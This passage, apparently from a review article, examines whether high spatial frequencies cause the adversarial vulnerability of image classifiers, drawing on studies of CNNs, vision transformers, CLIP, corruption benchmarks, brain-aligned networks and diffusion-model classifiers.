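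Convolutional networks were about equally accurate on adversarial and ordinary images when the images contained only their lowest frequencies. As the researchers restored higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40%, because the networks regained useful detail, and then fell to 0% as the rest of the perturbation returned. Accuracy on the ordinary images kept rising. The damaging part of the perturbation was therefore mostly at middle and high frequencies.

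For the transformers, accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on clean images even when the filter kept only low frequencies, and the gap widened quickly as the filter let in middle frequencies. With no filter, accuracy on adversarial images again fell to 0%. The same patterns appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with four attack methods.

This agrees with the controlled experiments by Ortega Caro and colleagues described earlier, in which transformers and convolutional networks with very large kernels had lower-frequency perturbations but were still easy to fool. A different architecture can change the best frequency for an attack without making the attack fail.

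However, transformers do not always favour low frequencies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Attacks restricted to low frequencies needed an ℓ∞ limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255. These perturbations, about eight times as large, left visible wavy patterns.

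Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, describe their low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet as imperceptible. They limited the perturbations to 4/255 and attacked a convolutional network that was already sensitive to low and middle frequencies. Whether a low-frequency attack is visible depends on how strong it must be to fool the particular network.

Nie and colleagues attribute CLIP's preference to its training data and method as well as its architecture, and report the same preference in other large vision-language models. Chen and colleagues studied transformers that classified much smaller datasets, and the two groups drew the line between low and high frequency in different places, so their results need not conflict. Still, the results rule out the simple generalization that transformers are vulnerable at low frequencies and convolutional networks at high ones.

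### Errors without any change in power

Some changes to an image cause errors without altering its power spectrum. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about images. One of their changes was a cyclic shift, which moves the picture sideways or vertically and wraps the displaced edge around to the other side. This changes the phase of each wave but not its strength.

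The main model, Qwen3-VL-2B, changed its answer after 6.2% of the shifts, and 16.8% of the images had at least one shift that changed the answer. Across all the changes, including rotation, scaling and added text, 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer. These were ordinary alterations rather than perturbations found by an attack, and most altered far more of the image than an adversarial limit would allow.

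Wani and colleagues suggest that such failures occur when coarse and fine content become misaligned. That may apply to some of their other changes, but a shift moves coarse and fine content together, so they stay aligned. A more likely cause here is that the encoder cuts the image into a fixed grid of patches, and a shift changes which part of the picture falls in each patch. An explanation based only on which frequencies a network uses would not account for such errors.

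### The trade-off on corrupted images

Making a network less sensitive to high frequencies can make it more sensitive to other disturbances. Yin and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. The network with a low-pass front end filtered every image with B = 15 before classifying it, in both training and testing. AutoAugment trains a network on images altered in a variety of ways, which its designers chose for accuracy on clean images.

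| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained with Gaussian noise | Low-pass front end | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 87% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 69% | 83% | 60% | 86% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 82% | 79% | 89% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 77% | 57% | 69% | 95% |
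| Average of all 15 | 77% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 86% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, from 54% to 69%. But it cut accuracy on fog from 90% to 73% and on clean images from 96% to 87%. Yin and colleagues attribute this pattern to frequency, because noise and blur mostly alter an image's high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter its low ones. Across the benchmark, the three methods that make a network favour low frequencies (adversarial training, Gaussian noise and the low-pass front end) helped more when a larger share of the corruption's power was at high frequencies.

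The adversarially trained network scored lower on foggy images partly because it was less accurate on all images. It was also more sensitive to fog, which lowered its accuracy by about 15 points relative to clean images, compared with 6 points for the standard network. Reduced contrast lowered its accuracy by about 10 points and the standard network's by 14, so its lower score on low-contrast images is not evidence that it was more sensitive to reduced contrast. The stronger evidence for a trade-off on contrast is the 37-point drop in the network trained with Gaussian noise.

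The low-pass front end is the most direct test of filtering, and its results depend heavily on the type of corruption. It gave the best accuracy on both kinds of blur, as expected, since blurring mainly removes frequencies that the filter removes anyway. But it raised accuracy on impulse noise by only six points, to 60%, although the filter should remove most of the noise's power. Training with Gaussian noise, which removes no frequencies, gave 83%, so training on noise at all frequencies helped more than filtering out the frequencies where most of the impulse noise was.

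On ImageNet images corrupted by fog, a very mild high-pass front end, which removed only the waves that are constant along at least one axis, raised accuracy from 57% to 65%, while a low-pass front end lowered it to 40%. The high-pass front end also raised accuracy on images with reduced contrast from 44% to 49%. On CIFAR-10, a similar high-pass filter slightly lowered accuracy on fog, so the effect of high-pass filtering also depends on the dataset.

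### Where the frequency explanation of corruptions fails

Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that matched fog's typical strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the mildest level and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. If frequency alone explained the results, this training should have made the network robust to fog.

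Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse content, because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that a spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, so random waves can match the spectrum of fog without producing its structured haze over the scene.

Maiya and colleagues dispute the wider conclusion that training on low-frequency perturbations cannot help. In their experiments, networks adversarially trained on low-frequency perturbations resisted attacks at those frequencies. The two results are compatible, because in both, training on low frequencies improved robustness to similar low-frequency perturbations. The improvement did not transfer from artificial noise to real fog.

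AutoAugment shows that the trade-off can be avoided. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair, it raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and contrast. The exception was pixelation. In the Fourier heat map, the network trained with AutoAugment was still less robust than the standard network at some frequencies. None of these results concern adversarial attacks, and average accuracy on ordinary corruptions is a poor guide to robustness against such attacks.

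### Filtering as a defence against attacks

Chen and colleagues propose filtering out the middle and high frequencies of adversarial images to protect convolutional networks. Their results suggest a modest benefit, since accuracy on filtered adversarial images peaked at around 40%, far below the accuracy on clean images. They also applied the filter only after attacking the unfiltered network, so the attacker could not adapt to it.

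A low-pass filter also gives CLIP only partial protection. Nie and colleagues tested one on 16 datasets against AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, with perturbations limited to 4/255. They compared it with their own method, Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), which treats a large change in CLIP's representation of an image after low-pass filtering as a sign of an attack. When CSR detects such a change, it adjusts the image's pixels to move the representation towards that of the filtered image and away from that of the unfiltered one.

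| Datasets | No defence, clean images | No defence, attacked | Low-pass filter, attacked | CSR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 79.4% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 66.4% |
| Fine-grained classes | 76.2% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 60.3% |
| Scenes | 40.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 34.2% |
| Specialised images | 39.2% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 32.6% |

Filtering recovered the smallest share of clean-image accuracy for fine-grained classes, such as pet breeds and car models. It also lowered accuracy on clean images of these classes by eight points. Telling similar classes apart often requires fine detail, which filtering removes along with the perturbation.

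The CSR results probably overstate its robustness. With a PGD attack of the same size, CSR was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones for three of the four groups. For scenes, accuracy was 43.8% under attack and 39.8% without. A worst-case attack on the combined system could not raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so the attacks in this comparison were far from the worst case. The results do show that attacks on CLIP leave a recognisable trace at middle and high frequencies, which makes them easier to detect when the attacker is not trying to hide it.

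### Training a network to use low frequencies

A network that learns to use low frequencies might be more robust than one that only receives filtered images. Bernhard and colleagues first trained CIFAR-10 networks on low-pass images and applied the same filter at test time. Networks with stricter filters were less sensitive to high-frequency noise. But adversarial perturbations against a network limited to a 12 by 12 block of the lowest frequencies were mostly low-frequency, in the range the network still used.

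They also tried a softer constraint on networks that receive full images. During training, they penalized any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on a low-pass copy. They then attacked the networks with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. The constraint gave no robustness on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN the network kept 41% accuracy under attack.

Bernhard and colleagues attribute this large difference to the data. The information that identifies a house number is mostly in strong, coarse waves, while in CIFAR-10 the identifying information extends across the spectrum. The two-feature illustration suggests one way this could matter. If a few strong features are enough to classify the images accurately, a network can ignore the weak ones and place its boundary far from the images. But if the remaining low-frequency content still includes weak but useful patterns, the network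 will use them, and an attacker can reverse them.

The penalty can also leave the network sensitive to other changes in the fine waves, because it compares each training image only with its low-pass copy. It does not limit sensitivity to coarse waves either. Adversarial training has these weaknesses to a lesser degree because it searches for the most damaging change at each step.

Maiya and colleagues combined the two approaches by weighting the frequencies of the perturbations used in adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving more weight to the lower half of the spectrum made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. At the highest weight tested on ImageNet, however, robustness fell steeply, which they attribute to giving too little weight to frequencies just above the middle of the range. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose and then fell steeply as the weight increased,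 because high-frequency perturbations matter more there.

These results suggest that robust training has to cover whichever frequencies an attacker can exploit. A network trained only on low frequencies remains vulnerable to attacks at high ones, and the right balance can differ between datasets.

### Sharpening instead of blurring

Strengthening an image's high frequencies can sometimes protect it, although the usual advice is to remove them. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) sharpen images before an attack. They use a Laplacian filter to measure how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours, then add a quarter or less of this difference back to the image.

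They studied attacks that transfer from one network to another. To find what different networks have in common, they averaged the perturbations for ten networks on the same image and compared the average with the image's Laplacian response. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, was about −0.2. Two unrelated patterns of 150,528 pixel values would typically have a similarity within a few thousandths of zero.

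The negative sign means that the shared perturbation partly weakens the image's own fine detail. Sharpening counteracts this by strengthening the detail beforehand, while blurring would weaken it further. On average, sharpening reduced the success rate of untargeted transfer attacks by 12.7 percentage points. For attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, the success rate fell from 10.7% to 4.1%.

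The effect is real but limited. A cosine similarity of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the averaged perturbation's power, and the similarity was close to zero for a perturbation designed on a single network. The defence also targets attackers without access to the network. But the effect shows why treating all high-frequency content as the problem is unsafe, since the same band contains both evidence for the correct label and the changes that hide it.

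### Networks trained to match brain recordings

People are much harder to fool than networks, so researchers have tried training networks to represent images more like the brain does. This makes networks more robust, and one proposed reason is that it makes them rely more on low spatial frequencies. The best-known case for this explanation is a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues (not the team that tested non-robust features), which reported that networks aligned with brain activity relied more on low frequencies, and that biasing ordinary networks towards low frequencies also made them more robust.

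Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this explanation in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026). They asked whether robustness comes from low frequencies or from the human channel described earlier, which they set at 28 to 56 cycles per image. The earlier work could not separate the two possibilities because it used Gaussian blur, which fades out fine detail gradually. On a 224-pixel image, a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, the setting that had worked best, still keeps half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 6% at 56.

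The study started with seven neurally guided networks. Each was a ResNet-18 that learned to classify images from 50 ImageNet classes while making its second-to-last layer resemble the activity in one region of the human visual system. The regions ranged from the primary visual cortex (V1), which processes images first, to the temporal-occipital area (TO), which is involved in recognising objects. Of the four control networks, one had no guidance, one learned to match random signals, and two learned to match brain responses to the wrong images.

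Guidance from later regions improved robustness more than guidance from earlier regions, and the controls showed no improvement. Robustness here means accuracy under PGD attacks, summarised over ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

#### What the correlations show

Shao and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network used by attacking it and measuring how the power of the successful perturbations was divided among six frequency bands. They call this reliance, but it is closer to sensitivity as defined earlier, since it shows which frequencies an attacker can exploit most efficiently. They then compared how much each network's share of power in a band differed from the unguided network's with how much robustness the network gained, and found a clear relationship in four of the six bands.

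| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with gain in robustness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 | < 0.001 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

More robust networks had a larger share of their perturbation power in the lowest band and in the human channel, and a smaller share in the highest band. They also had a smaller share between 7 and 14 cycles, a frequency range below the human channel. A simple scale from fragile high frequencies to robust low ones cannot explain this pattern.

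The result for 7 to 14 cycles is the least certain. A standard correction for testing six bands would require a p-value below about 0.008, and this is the only one of the four correlations that misses that threshold. The bands are also not independent, because their shares must add up to 100% and a rise in one forces a fall elsewhere.

Even the correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence of causation, because it comes from ten networks that differ mainly in which brain region guided them. Any property of the networks that changes steadily from early to late regions would correlate with robustness in the same way, whether or not it contributes to robustness.

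#### The causal test

Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to favour particular frequencies without using any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left only the chosen frequency band intact. In the other bands, they kept the strength of each wave but randomised its phase, so the waves no longer lined up to form edges and shapes. Only the chosen band then carried reliable information in those images. They trained five networks for each condition and tested all of them on normal images.

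The perturbation spectra confirmed that the training had moved the networks towards the intended frequency bands, but the effects on robustness were very different from what the correlations suggest.

- Favouring the human channel made networks less robust than the baseline, and the stronger version was worse than the weaker one.
- Favouring low frequencies, in three different versions, left robustness about the same or improved it slightly.
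- Favouring both together, which came closest to the frequency profile of the guided networks, again made networks less robust than the baseline.

Neural guidance changed the frequency profile only a little but improved robustness substantially, while training on low frequencies changed the profile much more and improved robustness much less. If the change in frequency were the main cause of the improvement, the larger change should have produced the larger gain.

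The researchers also scrambled one band and left the rest intact, to test whether networks need that band to be robust. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Low frequencies therefore seem to contribute to robustness, while the human channel has no special role despite its near-perfect correlation.

Shao and colleagues measured which of 1,000 images each network represented similarly and compared the results with one person's brain responses to the same images. The networks trained on particular frequency bands matched the brain hardly any better than the baseline did, apart from small gains in early visual areas for one low-frequency version. This suggests that the training changed which frequencies the networks used but didn't teach them which patterns to extract from those frequencies.

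This is the best available test of whether a frequency profile produces robustness, because the networks shared an architecture and training settings and differed only in the altered images. But scrambled images look unnatural, so training on them may have changed more than the balance of frequencies, and some of those changes could have offset a real benefit. Shao and colleagues also note that the brain's preference for certain frequencies may come from how its cells are wired, and altering the training images cannot reproduce that wiring.

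In an earlier study, Li and colleagues built a preference for low frequencies into the network with a fixed low-pass layer at the input, and found that it improved robustness. But such a layer also changes the gradients that an attack follows, so the network may have seemed more robust only because the attack worked less well. Testing it with an attack that accounts for the layer would help settle this.

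### Similar spectra, different robustness

Diffusion models are another case in which frequency does not predict robustness. These models learn to generate images by removing noise. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of a frozen CIFAR-10 diffusion model.

Perturbations against this classifier had relatively little power at high frequencies, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier resisted small perturbations better than a standard network did, but it was much less robust to larger ones than the adversarially trained network. Having perturbations with little high-frequency power therefore does not guarantee that a network will resist larger perturbations.

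Imitating the diffusion model's representations still helped. When Huang and colleagues encouraged a classifier to do this during adversarial training, it became more accurate on both clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. As with neural guidance, the classifier benefited from learning representations, and their frequency profile is only one of their properties.

### Cause, partial cause or marker?

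High spatial frequencies partly cause vulnerability in some networks, but in many others they are mainly correlated with it. Removing them does not make networks robust, since networks that receive only low frequencies are still easy to fool. ImageNet networks can also be more vulnerable at low and middle frequencies than at high ones.

High frequency helps explain fragility on datasets such as CIFAR-10, where high-frequency patterns are useful for classification but have so little power that they are easy to reverse. Weak low-frequency patterns can be just as fragile, as the colour balance example showed.

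This also explains why adversarial training consistently shifts a network's sensitivity towards lower frequencies. It penalises reliance on any pattern that a small perturbation can reverse, and in photographs many of those patterns are high-frequency. Training a network to favour low frequencies selects patterns by frequency rather than fragility, so it removes some fragile patterns, keeps others and discards some robust detail. This is consistent with robustness gains that are small on most datasets and large on SVHN, where low-frequency content is nearly enough for the task.
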